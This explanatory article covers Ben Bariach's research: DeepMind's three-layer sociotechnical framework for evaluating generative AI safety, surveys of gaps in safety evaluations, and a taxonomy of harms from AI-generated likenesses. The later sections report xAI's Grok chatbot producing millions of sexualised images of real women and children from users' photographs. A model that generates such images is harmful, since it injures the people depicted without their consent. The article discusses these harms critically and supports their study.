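# Ben Bariach and the Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI

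## The three-layer framework of October 2023 and Bariach's part in it

Ben Bariach is a specialist in AI safety and governance who has worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Ben Bariach*, he has a bachelor's degree in law and a master's in the Social Science of the Internet, which he studied for at the University of Oxford from September 2021 to September 2023. He was leading Google DeepMind's Operational Ethics & Safety team when he, Hogan and McBride published an essay on AI-generated images with the institute in February 2024. According to Google DeepMind's advertisement *Operational Ethics & Safety Manager*, managers in this field help research and product teams think through the downstream effects of the company's research. Since October 2025 Bariach has also been a part-time doctoral student at Oxford, where he studies the ethics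 and governance of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text or images.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, October 2023) proposed a framework for evaluating the safety of generative AI. Its 13 authors were all at Google DeepMind, with Laura Weidinger listed first and Bariach tenth. The paper does not state who contributed what, so it is fairest to credit the ideas to the whole group.

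The group uses "generative AI system" to mean a model that takes in and produces any mix of text, images, audio and video, along with any later tuning and any filters on its inputs or outputs. The term refers to the system just before a company builds it into a product. Safety evaluation means measuring the harm such a system has done or might do, and judging the result against a standard such as "safe enough". Some evaluation is exploratory, with testers probing a system to see what they find. In directed evaluation, testers choose a harm, decide what observable thing will stand for it, measure that, and judge the result. Every step involves value judgments, because someone has to decide which harms to look for and how much harm is acceptable.

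"Safety" has a broad meaning here. The follow-up survey, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), defines it as the absence or successful mitigation of danger or harm. This definition covers stereotyping and worse pay for illustrators as well as help with biological weapons.

### The argument from safety engineering

A sociotechnical approach treats a technology, the people who use it and the institutions around it as one system. Weidinger and colleagues take much of their case for this approach from safety engineering, and above all from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions used to check a complex process by listing its components or steps, working out how each could fail, and treating the sum of those assessments as the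 safety of the whole. Leveson recounts in an MIT News interview that aerospace engineers created a different approach, called system safety, in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles. She states its principle in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), as quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering* (2014): "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

Leveson's slides for a USENIX conference give the example of the lithium battery fires on the Boeing 787. Various electronics shut down, including the ventilation, and the crew could not redirect the smoke outside the cabin. The software's requirements were unsafe, but the software met all of them, so an engineer who checked it against them would have passed it.

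The group applies this to AI and argues that a score for what a model can do is only a proxy for harm, because people suffer harm outside the test, in their work, their beliefs or their dealings with others. Harm can also come from a combination of model, user and institution even when each looks acceptable alone. So a capability is neither safe nor dangerous until someone specifies the context. A made-up fact in a tool for writing fiction may be exactly what the user wanted, while the same output in a news application could mislead thousands of people.

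The analogy with aircraft is good up to a point, but the developers of a "general-purpose" AI system, unlike an aircraft's designers, may not know who will use it or for what. Weidinger and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to choose which contexts to test. They suggest that evaluators write out hypothetical uses step by step, beginning with the high-risk ones, and later monitor how people actually use the system. This is sensible advice, though it implies that evaluators cannot know some of the relevant context before release. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) still borrows from older fields, adding transport and pharmaceutical engineering to the models.

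### What each layer covers

The **capability layer** covers the AI system and its parts in isolation. Evaluators measure, for instance, how often a model's outputs contain factual errors or stereotypes, and whether it performs worse in some languages. They can also search the training data for private information, examine the filters that block unwanted material, and record how much energy the system uses to produce an answer.

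Human annotators do part of this work by judging outputs against written criteria. Benchmarks automate it by comparing a model's outputs with the intended results for a fixed set of tasks, and they cost little enough that developers can run them repeatedly during training. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or other models try to provoke a system into producing harmful output.

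These methods have faults. Annotators are rarely representative of the population, and the usual practice of merging their ratings into one "correct" label can erase minority views. Benchmarks often support narrower conclusions than their titles imply. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test for harmful stereotyping that relied on associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". Red teamers find only the failures they think to test for, and new kinds typically appear once the public has the system. Better tests would fix some of these problems, but no capability test includes the person who will use the output or that person's reason for wanting it, so it can give only an early indication of harm.

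The **human interaction layer** covers what happens to people when they use a system or encounter its outputs. Evaluators check whether the product works for its users, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it has side effects such as overreliance. This layer also includes effects on the workers who label toxic outputs. Evaluation here always requires human participants. Some researchers had proposed simulating them with language models, but in 2023 the group judged those methods too immature to support safety decisions.

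In a behavioural experiment, researchers control the conditions and vary one thing at a time to look for a mechanism that holds across many products. User research concerns a particular application. Its methods include interviews, surveys, observation in a workplace such as a hospital, and A/B tests, in which two groups of users get different versions of a feature. Researchers can also monitor a deployed system without intervening. For example, on a platform where people practised the board game Go with an AI teacher, researchers found changes in players' skill and style that were visible after the sessions ended.

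Monitoring captures ordinary use but rarely isolates a cause. A controlled laboratory task gives better evidence of cause, but it is contrived and may reveal little about how people ordinarily use a system. Study participants also tend to be white, educated and from rich countries. Checking that a product works for everyone can itself cause harm, because evaluators need data on traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, and collecting it may expose people or force fluid identities into fixed categories. Even a faultless study of individual users would miss an effect that is tiny for each person but large across a population.

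The **systemic impact layer** covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Some effects exist only at this scale. For example, if many people write with the same few models, their work may grow more alike without any of them noticing. But a systemic effect can also be as local as a change in how one clinic provides care.

One method is the pilot or staged release, in which an institution adopts the system under close observation. Ethnographers who studied an earlier, non-generative AI system this way found that it amplified unfair discrimination in a police force. Analysts can also assess impacts before deployment, by working through structured questions about likely harms, or afterwards, using employment figures, interviews and incident records. Forecasters compare what a model can do with the tasks that make up a job.

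Each of these leaves a large gap. A pilot may show an effect that wide adoption later cancels out. Assessments after the fact come too late to prevent the harm they document, and AI's influence is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the same years. A forecast that a job is "exposed" to AI does not show whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job.

### How the layers fit together

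The boundaries between the layers are gradual. Red teaming belongs to the capability layer when it catalogues harmful outputs, and to the human interaction layer when it measures how hard it was for the tester to get them. The same risk can also appear at all three layers. For dangerous biological information, Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing whether a model will produce it, testing how likely people are to follow hazardous instructions by accident while using the model as a laboratory assistant, and modelling how a new biohazard might be distributed.

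Social conditions also affect what a model does. Developers adapt their models with data labelled by human annotators, whose opinions and backgrounds shape the labels.

The group says that the layers are neither a ranking nor a sequence. Before a model is finished, one team could be auditing its training data while psychologists run experiments on trust and economists study what a comparable older technology did to employment. Some of the evidence has to come later, however, because the group also writes that researchers can measure societal harms empirically only once a system is in use. Before release, they have to rely on forecasts and comparisons. The group discusses this difficulty as Collingridge's dilemma, in which information about a technology becomes more accurate over time while evaluation loses power to change it. In January 2026, in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, Bariach applied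 the dilemma to world models, AI systems that simulate how an environment behaves, and argued for analysing them while their designs can still change.

### The misinformation case

"Misinformation harm" is too broad to measure directly. In an extended case study, Weidinger and colleagues therefore divide misinformation into narrower concepts, such as factuality, deception and public trust, and look for measures of each.

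The obvious concept to test at the capability layer is factuality. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model gives false answers that it has learned from imitating human writing. Other tests check a model's statements against Wikipedia, or have annotators judge whether an identified source supports them, usually without considering how trustworthy the source is. Falsehood alone is a poor guide to harm, since a video of a cat scuba diving is false but misleads nobody. The group therefore adds credibility and societal relevance. Automated scores of image realism exist for credibility, but they match human perception poorly. Societal relevance matters because a fake video of police violence can do more damage just before an election. There was no ready metric for it, and the group looks to journalists and fact-checkers to draw up criteria.

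The main concept at the human interaction layer is deception. Researchers show participants a mix of synthetic and human-made material and record whether they can tell the two apart and whether they spot the misinformation. Related experiments on persuasion measure whether exposure to synthetic content changes people's political or factual beliefs.

Suppose a chatbot scores well on TruthfulQA. It makes few errors, but they are fluent, and users trust it because it is usually right. In an experiment, they accept most of the errors. The chatbot has passed at the capability layer and failed at the human interaction layer, even though there may be nothing wrong with the benchmark, much like the 787's software. The reverse can also happen. An image generator that produces scuba-diving cats on request would do badly on a test of factuality but deceive no one.

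Good results in a user study can likewise hide a problem at the systemic impact layer. Suppose a developer labels all its synthetic images and study participants no longer mistake them for photographs. Earlier research on labelling found an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some content may make people readier to believe content without them. Weidinger and colleagues wanted researchers to test whether this holds for generative AI. If it does, the developer's labels could lend credibility to unlabelled fakes from elsewhere. The public could also start dismissing genuine footage as synthetic.

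Evaluators could detect such changes by tracking public trust in the media over time. They could also estimate how much AI-generated false content people encounter by extending an earlier study that measured fake news in nationally representative samples of Americans' mobile, desktop and television use. Another study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system.

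These are the least convincing measures in the case study, at least as tests of a particular system. A fall in public trust has many causes, and a survey can't attribute it to one company's model. The Stack Overflow comparison comes closer to isolating a cause, because the places with less access serve as a rough control group. A bad result at the systemic impact layer may often reflect the effects of a whole industry. The group also gives no rule for weighing a good result at one layer against a bad one at another. It wants expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the affected people to decide what counts as acceptable, and it expects the answer to differ between uses.

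### Who carries out the evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues give the lead at each layer to those best placed to do the work. Model developers lead on capability because they know and control what they are building. Application developers lead on human interaction because they adapt a model to a particular use and often hold data on how customers behave. Governments, civic groups and other third parties, which may have specialist knowledge of a field such as finance or public health, lead on systemic impact. Governments in particular have a duty to consider public safety over the long term. Responsibility for each layer is still shared. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), DeepMind's summary for general readers, places "designated public authorities" beside application developers at the human interaction layer.

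The problem with this arrangement is that companies would judge their own products. When one company makes both the model and the application, which the group acknowledges is common, that company leads on two of the three layers and has a commercial interest in passing. The group worked for such a company.

They reply that testing by developers and testing by independent evaluators serve different purposes, and that both are necessary. Developers use evaluations to steer a model while they build it. But under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and a team that tunes a model against a particular toxicity test may raise the score more than it improves the model. Developers should therefore never see or be able to reconstruct the tests used to assure the public, and the people who run those tests should be separate from the people who build the system.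 Outside organisations, working somewhat as auditors do, would make this separation more credible and easier to maintain. Within companies, they want skilled evaluation teams, separate from the developers, whose results reach decision-makers early enough to influence a release.

This deals better with gaming than with the company's power over access. An outside evaluator can do little at the capability layer without access to the model, and before release the company decides whether to grant it. Weidinger and colleagues accept that outside testing of proprietary, unreleased systems may need new infrastructure and incentives. But they don't say who should be able to compel access or who should pay, so under their framework independent testing before release still depends on the company's cooperation.

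## What the surveys of 2023 and 2024 found missing

In the October 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the safety evaluations that researchers and companies had published. They sorted these by kind of harm, layer and modality (the form of an output, such as text, image, audio or video) and found gaps in all three. The same 13 authors and three more colleagues then redid the survey and published the new version in October 2024 in the proceedings of a conference on AI ethics. Maribeth Rauh was listed first and Bariach twelfth of the 16 authors.

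The group stopped collecting data on 10 October 2023 for the original survey and on 15 December 2023 for the 2024 version, so the two sets of numbers are about two months apart and both date from 2023.

### How the group collected the evaluations

For the original survey, the authors and their reviewers pooled the evaluations they knew of. This was quick, but the results depended on which research communities they followed. For the 2024 version, Rauh and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations for work published since January 2018. Their searches combined the names of harms and well-known models with terms such as "audit" and "impact assessment". They also read the technical documents that companies release with their models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They compiled a public repository of more than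 200 evaluations, labelled by method, harm area, layer and modality. They recorded the test's modality separately from the model's, because people can run a text-only test on a model that also makes images.

The rules for inclusion stayed much the same. An evaluation had to be either a set of inputs with a metric or a method applied to a system, such as red teaming or a user study. The publication also had to report results from a generative AI system.

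The six harm areas combine earlier lists, and the group does not claim they are original. The last column of the table shows which areas each version identified as especially short of evaluations.

| Harm area | What it covers | Example | Least covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Misrepresenting groups of people; hateful or offensive content | Drawing only Christian churches when asked for "a house of worship" | |
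| Misinformation | Producing or spreading false or misleading information | A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that news outlets reported as real | |
| Information and safety | Revealing private or hazardous information | Reproducing private images from the training data | 2023 |
| Malicious use | Making fraud, weapons or other deliberate harm cheaper or easier | Mass production of deepfakes, realistic fake images of people | 2024 |
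| Human autonomy and integrity | Undermining people's control over their own decisions | A trusted chatbot that nudges its user into unsafe behaviour | 2023 and 2024 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Worsening inequality; damage to the economy or to nature | Unfair pay for the workers who label data | 2023 and 2024 |

These headings are broad. In the detailed 2023 taxonomy, for example, "human autonomy and integrity" covers emotional dependence on a model, the use of an artist's work without consent and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness.

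### The three gaps

In the 2023 version, 75% of the evaluations targeted text. In both versions, the group found four evaluations of audio output and none of video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed. The group's explanation is partly that language models came into wide use early, so researchers studied them early. Researchers had not established that most of the harm would come from text.

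The recordings used to train speech generators probably contain more of some dialects than others, so a system may speak the rarer ones badly. Researchers had documented such disparities in speech recognition, but Rauh and colleagues found no tool for measuring them in generative systems. Testing each modality separately also misses harms that come from combining them. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk, but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people.

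Even a risk area with many evaluations could be poorly covered. Weidinger and colleagues counted 83 evaluations of representation harms. Sixty of them covered only text, and 17% measured bias through associations between binary gender and occupation, such as assuming that nurses are women. The 2024 version counted 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, 23% of them on gender and occupation. Several others looked only at binary gender or skin colour, and few dealt with age, disability, religion, nationality or class.

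The percentage rose from 17% to 23% in two months as the number of evaluations behind it went, by the group's count, from 14 to 21. In both versions, only six of these tested gender and occupation alone, so the rise doesn't mean that researchers had narrowed their focus. The rest included other demographic groups or stereotypes.

Malicious use also replaced information and safety harms on the list of least-covered areas. The 2024 paper gives no reason for the change, but the wider search or a change in labelling seems a likelier cause than a shift in the research itself within two months. The exact order of the neglected areas is a weak basis for conclusions.

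**Context.** According to Weidinger and Isaac, 85.6% of the evaluations in the 2023 version belonged to the capability layer, where evaluators test the system in isolation. Only 9.1% dealt with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact. (The summary list in the 2023 paper accidentally swaps the descriptions of this gap and the modality gap.)

Rauh and colleagues found the same imbalance, though it was less severe for human autonomy and for socioeconomic and environmental harms, two of the areas with the fewest evaluations. One plausible reading is that researchers produced many tests for harms that a benchmark can capture and few for harms that require studying people.

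The group gives several reasons for the imbalance. AI practitioners were used to automated benchmarks and preferred them, and when companies announced a model, they mainly disclosed capability results. Outsiders could send prompts to a proprietary model but couldn't inspect its training data or filters, which helps to explain why so many tests examined only outputs. Some of the missing tests may also exist but be unpublished. Weidinger and colleagues note that companies use user testing mostly to improve products and seldom disclose it when they use it to test for risks.

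### Limits of the counts

A count of zero is more informative than a high count. Zero means a developer has no ready-made evaluation for that harm in that modality, whereas 83 evaluations of a harm may all cover the same small part of it. Each evaluation also counts once, whatever its quality. Rauh and colleagues did not check the quality of the evaluations they included, and they warn against reading inclusion as an endorsement.

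The group counted only evaluations that had already been run on a generative system, which excluded tests that might have worked on one. For video, the excluded tests included a dataset for detecting religious hate speech on YouTube. "None for video" therefore means that the group found no published results from testing a video generator for safety, although some material for such a test did exist.

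The 2024 search covered only publications in English. Most of the team were born in Europe or the United States, and they acknowledge that their backgrounds may have shaped the scope of the review. Studies of harms in other parts of the world, written in other languages, would be missing from the counts, and the repository doesn't show how many there were. The two versions can't be used to show a trend because the team collected the data for each differently.

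The repository is still useful for finding tests. *24 Risk & Harms Evaluation Resources for Foundation Models*, a guide from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, lists what appears to be this repository, dates it to late 2023 and recommends it to readers who need more than the guide's other entries provide.

### How a test can measure the wrong thing

Adding more tests would not help if they were poorly designed. Operationalisation means choosing something observable to stand for a harm, as the group did for misinformation, and it always loses something. A test may capture only part of the harm, which Weidinger and colleagues call a failure of internal validity. It may also work for the cases it contains but reveal little about new situations, a failure of external validity.

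*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes the test item behind the "Norwegian" and "salmon" example. The item comes from StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a language model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. An ideal model would choose each kind of sentence half the time. The item opens with a speaker who likes Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelled. The model then has to rate whether the next sentence is more likely to be about an exchange student who stars in art shows and plays or about one who stars in the football team.

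StereoSet labels this item as a test of stereotypes about race. But Norwegian is a nationality, the opening sentence is about a fish, and neither continuation relates to it. The model's preference doesn't measure racial stereotyping, yet it counts towards the score as much as any other answer.

Blodgett and colleagues checked sampled items from four benchmarks against a list of such faults. In StereoSet, none of the sampled items of the salmon type was free of them, and 9% passed when the team ignored basic errors such as typos. Winogender, a benchmark on gender and occupation, did best, with 58% free of faults.

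StereoSet also covers some traits much more heavily than others. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that, when the items are added up, a model may look fairer overall by improving on the heavily covered traits while remaining biased about religion or gender.

Weidinger and colleagues recommend drawing on earlier research, experts and people with different perspectives to define a harm, and recording what the test leaves out. They also suggest comparing several tests of the same harm. If the results disagree, the tests are probably measuring different things. However, comparison would not catch a fault that all the tests share, and copying a popular test can easily spread such a fault.

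### Four remedies and their weaknesses

The first remedy in both versions is to reuse existing tests, which saves work and can create common standards. Winogender is an example of the danger in reusing tests. Its makers designed it for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. A typical item might mention a worker and a nurse and then use "he". A narrow test of whether a system relies on occupational stereotypes is appropriate for that task.

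Developers later adopted Winogender as a general test of bias in generative models. OpenAI drew on the same approach to test its image generator DALL-E 2, and researchers who built image tests from scratch also defined bias as a link between gender and occupation. This one narrow association thus became a standard measure of social discrimination, which helps explain the 17% and 23% in the surveys. A good result on such a test can give a false sense of security about the forms of bias it omits. Rauh and colleagues advise evaluators to find out what a test was originally for, record how its use spreads and treat it as a starting point for a new one.

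**Transcription** turns other modalities into text so that existing text tests can assess them. Evaluators can run speech through a recogniser, caption an image automatically or split a video into stills. The transcript leaves out information such as sarcasm and tone of voice. A fake recording of a real person can also be harmful because it uses that person's voice, even if the words are harmless, and a transcript would not show this.

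The transcribing software also makes its own mistakes. If a captioning system tends to call anyone on a motorcycle a man, a test based on its captions may show a gender bias different from the one in the images. The group still considers transcription a promising first step, as long as evaluators check its quality and also use tests made for the original modality.

**Using models as evaluators** means having one AI system write prompts intended to provoke another, or classify the other's outputs as harmful or safe. This is fast and cheap, lets researchers change the definition of harm without hiring new annotators, and spares people from reading disturbing material. The 2023 version proposed it for the modality gap. The 2024 version moved it to the risk gap and noted that such work was so far limited to text.

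When the evaluating model and the model being tested derive from the same base model, they may share blind spots, which the evaluation can amplify. Many evaluators are also proprietary models that outsiders can't inspect and that companies update, so another team may be unable to reproduce the result. Weidinger and colleagues add that using one model to evaluate another is better at catching unsafe outputs than at noticing what a model omits or does badly. Both versions recommend checking the evaluator's results against human judgments or established tests, which reduces the time the method saves.

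All three shortcuts mainly produce more capability tests. If developers used only these shortcuts, the surveys' counts of evaluations for neglected harms and modalities would rise, but the context gap would remain or grow.

To fill that gap, the 2024 version proposes borrowing methods from the social sciences, which are the methods of the human interaction and systemic impact layers. Researchers had already used some of them, for example to study how users become attached to AI "companions", so the obstacles are mostly practical. Experiments with people take time and money and may expose participants to harm, and Weidinger and colleagues point out that AI companies may lack the expertise and ethical review such experiments require. Rauh and colleagues suggest hiring from other disciplines, providing seed funding and forming long-term partnerships with outside experts. These suggestions are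 reasonable but cost far more than another benchmark, and the paper gives companies little reason to pay for them.

### What evaluation cannot settle

Even if all three gaps closed, the group would not expect evaluation to guarantee safety. Evaluators can't test for a failure that nobody has imagined, and some harms are hard to trace after they happen, especially when a small effect combines with a person's existing vulnerabilities. The group therefore wants developers to keep monitoring systems after release, to give people who are harmed a quick way to seek redress, and to be ready to delay or suspend a system.

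Evaluation would also still involve value judgments. Choosing to measure bias by gender and occupation is already a decision about whose treatment matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that measurements alone do not determine the final judgment of which model is "better". GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but an evaluator may rate it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

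The 2023 paper also discusses a limit that the 2024 version leaves out, Goodhart's law, which is the group's reason for keeping some tests from developers. Weidinger and colleagues explain how it can take effect without any intention to cheat. Once developers adjust a model to improve its score on a safety test, the test becomes a tool for building the product. This can be useful because it brings safety into development early, but the test can no longer provide independent assurance.

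Developers can read the public repository, so it is a poor source of tests to withhold from them. The group also wants evaluators to update the withheld tests over time. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Blodgett and colleagues could expose the salmon item because they had access to StereoSet. Weidinger and colleagues want independent evaluators to verify that their tests are valid, but anyone checking a secret test has to see it, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

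## Bariach's 2024 work on AI-generated likenesses

The 2023 taxonomy lists the non-consensual use of a person's likeness as a harm, but Weidinger and colleagues proposed no test of whether a model can generate such a likeness. Bariach, Hogan and McBride point out this omission in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, a preprint from June 2024. Bariach was an author of both papers and is listed first on the preprint, which he wrote with two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute: Bernie Hogan, a computational social scientist, and Keegan McBride, who studies technology and government.

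Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) had already set out part of the argument that February in *Faces of the Future*, after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on X. They asked why telling people that an image is fake remedies some harms but not others.

### What counts as a likeness

People made earlier "face-swap" deepfakes by replacing the face in an existing picture or video, which took suitable footage and some skill. A generative model trained on enough images of a person can reproduce that person's features in an entirely new scene. The essay's example is the "Balenciaga Pope", a widely shared image of Pope Francis in a designer puffer coat, made with the image generator Midjourney. The user needs only a keyboard, and the results are more realistic and harder to detect than older fakes. The technology also has benefits. The musician Grimes invited people to generate her voice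 in return for royalties, and job seekers use image models to improve their headshots.

Bariach and colleagues draw their definition of likeness from its legal history, including two American cases. In *Midler v. Ford*, the singer Bette Midler sued over a car commercial in which another singer imitated her voice. An appeals court ruled in 1988 that she had a claim, although the commercial used neither her name nor her picture. In *Brophy v. Almanzar*, a man sued the rapper Cardi B, whose legal surname is Almanzar, over an album cover that showed his back tattoo on another man's body. A jury ruled against him in 2022.

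In the essay, the authors define a likeness as the recognisable characteristics that are enough to distinguish a person from others, so it need not include a face. The definition does not specify who must recognise the person. Brophy's friends might recognise his tattoo at once, but a stranger would not. The same difficulty would affect any test of likeness generation. Ordinary annotators could judge whether a model had drawn Taylor Swift, but only people who knew a private person could judge whether it had drawn that person.

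### Seven kinds of harm

The authors drew their categories from existing research, most of it about deepfakes. The last column of the table applies the essay's distinction between harms that depend on deceiving the viewer and harms that do not.

| Harm | What happens | Does exposing the fake help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | A fake damages other people's opinion of the person shown | Mostly |
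| Sexual | Someone makes or shares sexual images of a person without consent | Not enough |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Someone makes or shares sexual images of a child | Not enough |
| Security | A criminal uses a likeness to impersonate someone, for example in a fraud | Mostly |
| Representational | An image demeans or stereotypes people | Not enough |
| Misinformation and truth degradation | Viewers believe in events that never happened, or stop trusting genuine images | Mostly |
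| Illocutionary | A fake forces the person shown to respond to it | The essay does not discuss it |

"Illocutionary" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes what a speaker does by saying something, such as promising or denying. A politician shown taking a bribe in a fake has to deny it, because some people will take silence as an admission. A label could make the denial less urgent, but it can't restore the time and attention already lost to the fake.

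The categories overlap, since a fake sexual image of a candidate could damage her reputation, mislead voters and force her to make a statement. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, sorts the harms by whether they fall on the person depicted, the public or related parties. This is tidier for a lawyer deciding who can sue, but Bariach and colleagues' categories are more useful for choosing a safeguard, because a measure that stops fraud may do nothing about sexual images.

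### Four questions for choosing a safeguard

Bariach and colleagues call a model's ability to depict someone from what it has already learned "indexical sufficiency". A famous person may appear in so many training images that a name in the prompt is enough. To depict someone the model has not learned, a user can upload a photograph and ask for an edit, or fine-tune the model (train it further) on pictures of that person. The model's developer can limit what the model learns in its original training or block prompts that name celebrities, but these measures do little about an uploaded photograph, which the company running the application is better placed to check. If the user fine-tunes a downloaded model on a home computer, both companies may have no chance to intervene.

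The harm from an AI-generated likeness may arise when someone makes the image or when someone shares it. The essay gives the example of a picture of an observant Jewish or Muslim politician eating pork, which may not upset the person who asked for it but can become harmful misinformation once it circulates. Social media platforms are mainly responsible for safeguards on sharing, but these come too late if making the image is already harmful.

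Automated filters can often recognise nudity, but some harms depend on context that isn't visible in the image. The pork picture shows only a person having a meal, so a filter would need information about who the person is and what they believe to detect the harm.

The safeguards that work depend on whether the prompt was benign or harmful. A developer can refuse an openly abusive request before the model produces anything. But if a user asks for a portrait of a named athlete and the model returns a sexualised one, a prompt filter would find nothing wrong, so the developer has to correct the model or check its outputs.

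An image model can probably already depict a well-known politician, so its developer could block the politician's name to prevent a fake photograph of their arrest. This would also block satire, because the same prompt might come from a satirist or a propagandist. Nothing in the picture is objectionable in itself, since a genuine photograph of an arrest would be news. The fake does most of its damage when people share it and viewers believe it, so a label removes most of the harm. The developer can embed a watermark, a signal that marks the image as synthetic, so that platforms can detect it and tell viewers.

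Bariach and colleagues are a little optimistic about this. Someone can remove a watermark or use a model that never adds one, and the "implied truth effect" in the misinformation case study suggests that labelling some fakes could make the rest more believable.

A sexual image of a private person made without consent calls for different measures. The user probably has to supply a photograph, so blocking famous names doesn't help. The person shown has reason to object as soon as the image exists, and sharing it makes the harm worse. A filter can usually detect the sexual content but not the lack of consent, and users often state plainly in the prompt what they want. If the image is labelled "AI-generated", viewers know the body is invented, but they still see a recognisable person in a sexual scene she never agreed to. The best opportunities to prevent this come when the developer decides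 what the model can produce and the application company decides which uploads and requests to accept, because after that platforms can only limit the spread.

### Grok and the photographs of real people

A large real case began at the end of 2025, when users started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women and children, often by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok's account on X, which xAI owns, posted the results publicly. According to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

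Estimates of how many images were sexualised vary with the definition. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times counted only images of women and put the figure at no less than 41%, or 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, included men and children and estimated 65%, or just over three million. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which implies more than 23,000 in total. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of the images in a separate collection showed people in minimal clothing and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. This implies that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the newspaper's figure.

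None of these percentages measures how many images depicted a real person without consent. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes, the Center did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs with pictures that Grok made from text alone. The newspaper's analysis has the same weakness, because it classified the images by what they showed. The paper's question about context applies here, because a bikini photograph that a woman posts herself can look much the same as one that a stranger makes from her office portrait.

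It is also useful here to ask what the model had already learned. Some of the women were musicians, actresses or influencers, but others seemed to be ordinary users of X. Grok didn't need to have learned their faces, because it was editing existing photographs. A developer who tested only whether the model could draw people by name would have missed the danger. The paper describes likeness generation as something a model can do after training on enough images of a person, which fits this case poorly. Grok's edits were closer to the older deepfakes, which also began with an existing picture, except that the user needed no skill.

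The distinction between making and sharing is less useful for dividing up responsibility, because Grok made and published an image in one step and one company controlled the model, the application and the platform. It is more useful for judging the company's response. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. The following week it barred requests to Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that users could still make sexual content privately on its app and website. X had mostly restricted sharing, which left much of the problem in place if making the image is itself harmful.

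X blamed the people writing the prompts. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt in July 2026 that xAI had later sued one of its users while itself facing lawsuits over the images. However, a harmful prompt does not settle who is responsible, because the company also received the request and could have refused it.

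IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform in June, despite the January restrictions. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. She is asking for the kind of early safeguard that the paper's questions support for sexual images.

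### Laws against publishing and laws against making

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, mainly concerns publication. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that it criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic. Admitting that an image is fake therefore doesn't exempt it from the law, which is consistent with the essay's view that exposing a sexual image as fake is not enough.

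Platforms must also remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this requirement on 19 May 2026, four months after the worst of the Grok episode. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, and the platforms covered are those that provide a forum for user-generated content.

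Applying the paper's questions to the Act shows a gap at the point where someone makes the image. A tool that produces images only for its user's private viewing doesn't seem to count as a forum. After an image is removed, a user can also generate a variation that is not an identical copy. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in swimwear, and a law on "intimate" images may not cover those.

The removal process also depends on the victim, who has to find the image and ask the platform to take it down. If the platform has not done so after 48 hours, she can complain to the FTC, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). This is better than having no remedy, but it resembles the illocutionary harm in the taxonomy, since a stranger makes the fake and the person shown has to deal with it.

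Minnesota tried to act earlier by prohibiting "nudification" technology itself, and xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick has no sympathy for such apps or for the company, but he thinks the law is far too broad and that xAI has a good First Amendment case. The paper gives a reason to intervene when images are made, but it doesn't resolve the legal difficulty of banning a tool without also banning its lawful uses.

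### What the paper leaves out

The paper covers only images, but *Midler v. Ford* was about a voice, and the essay discusses cloned voices, imitated writing styles and a fake recording of Joe Biden telling New Hampshire voters not to vote. Someone would have to work out how the questions apply to sound. For instance, a filter that recognises nudity has no obvious equivalent for a cloned voice speaking harmless words.

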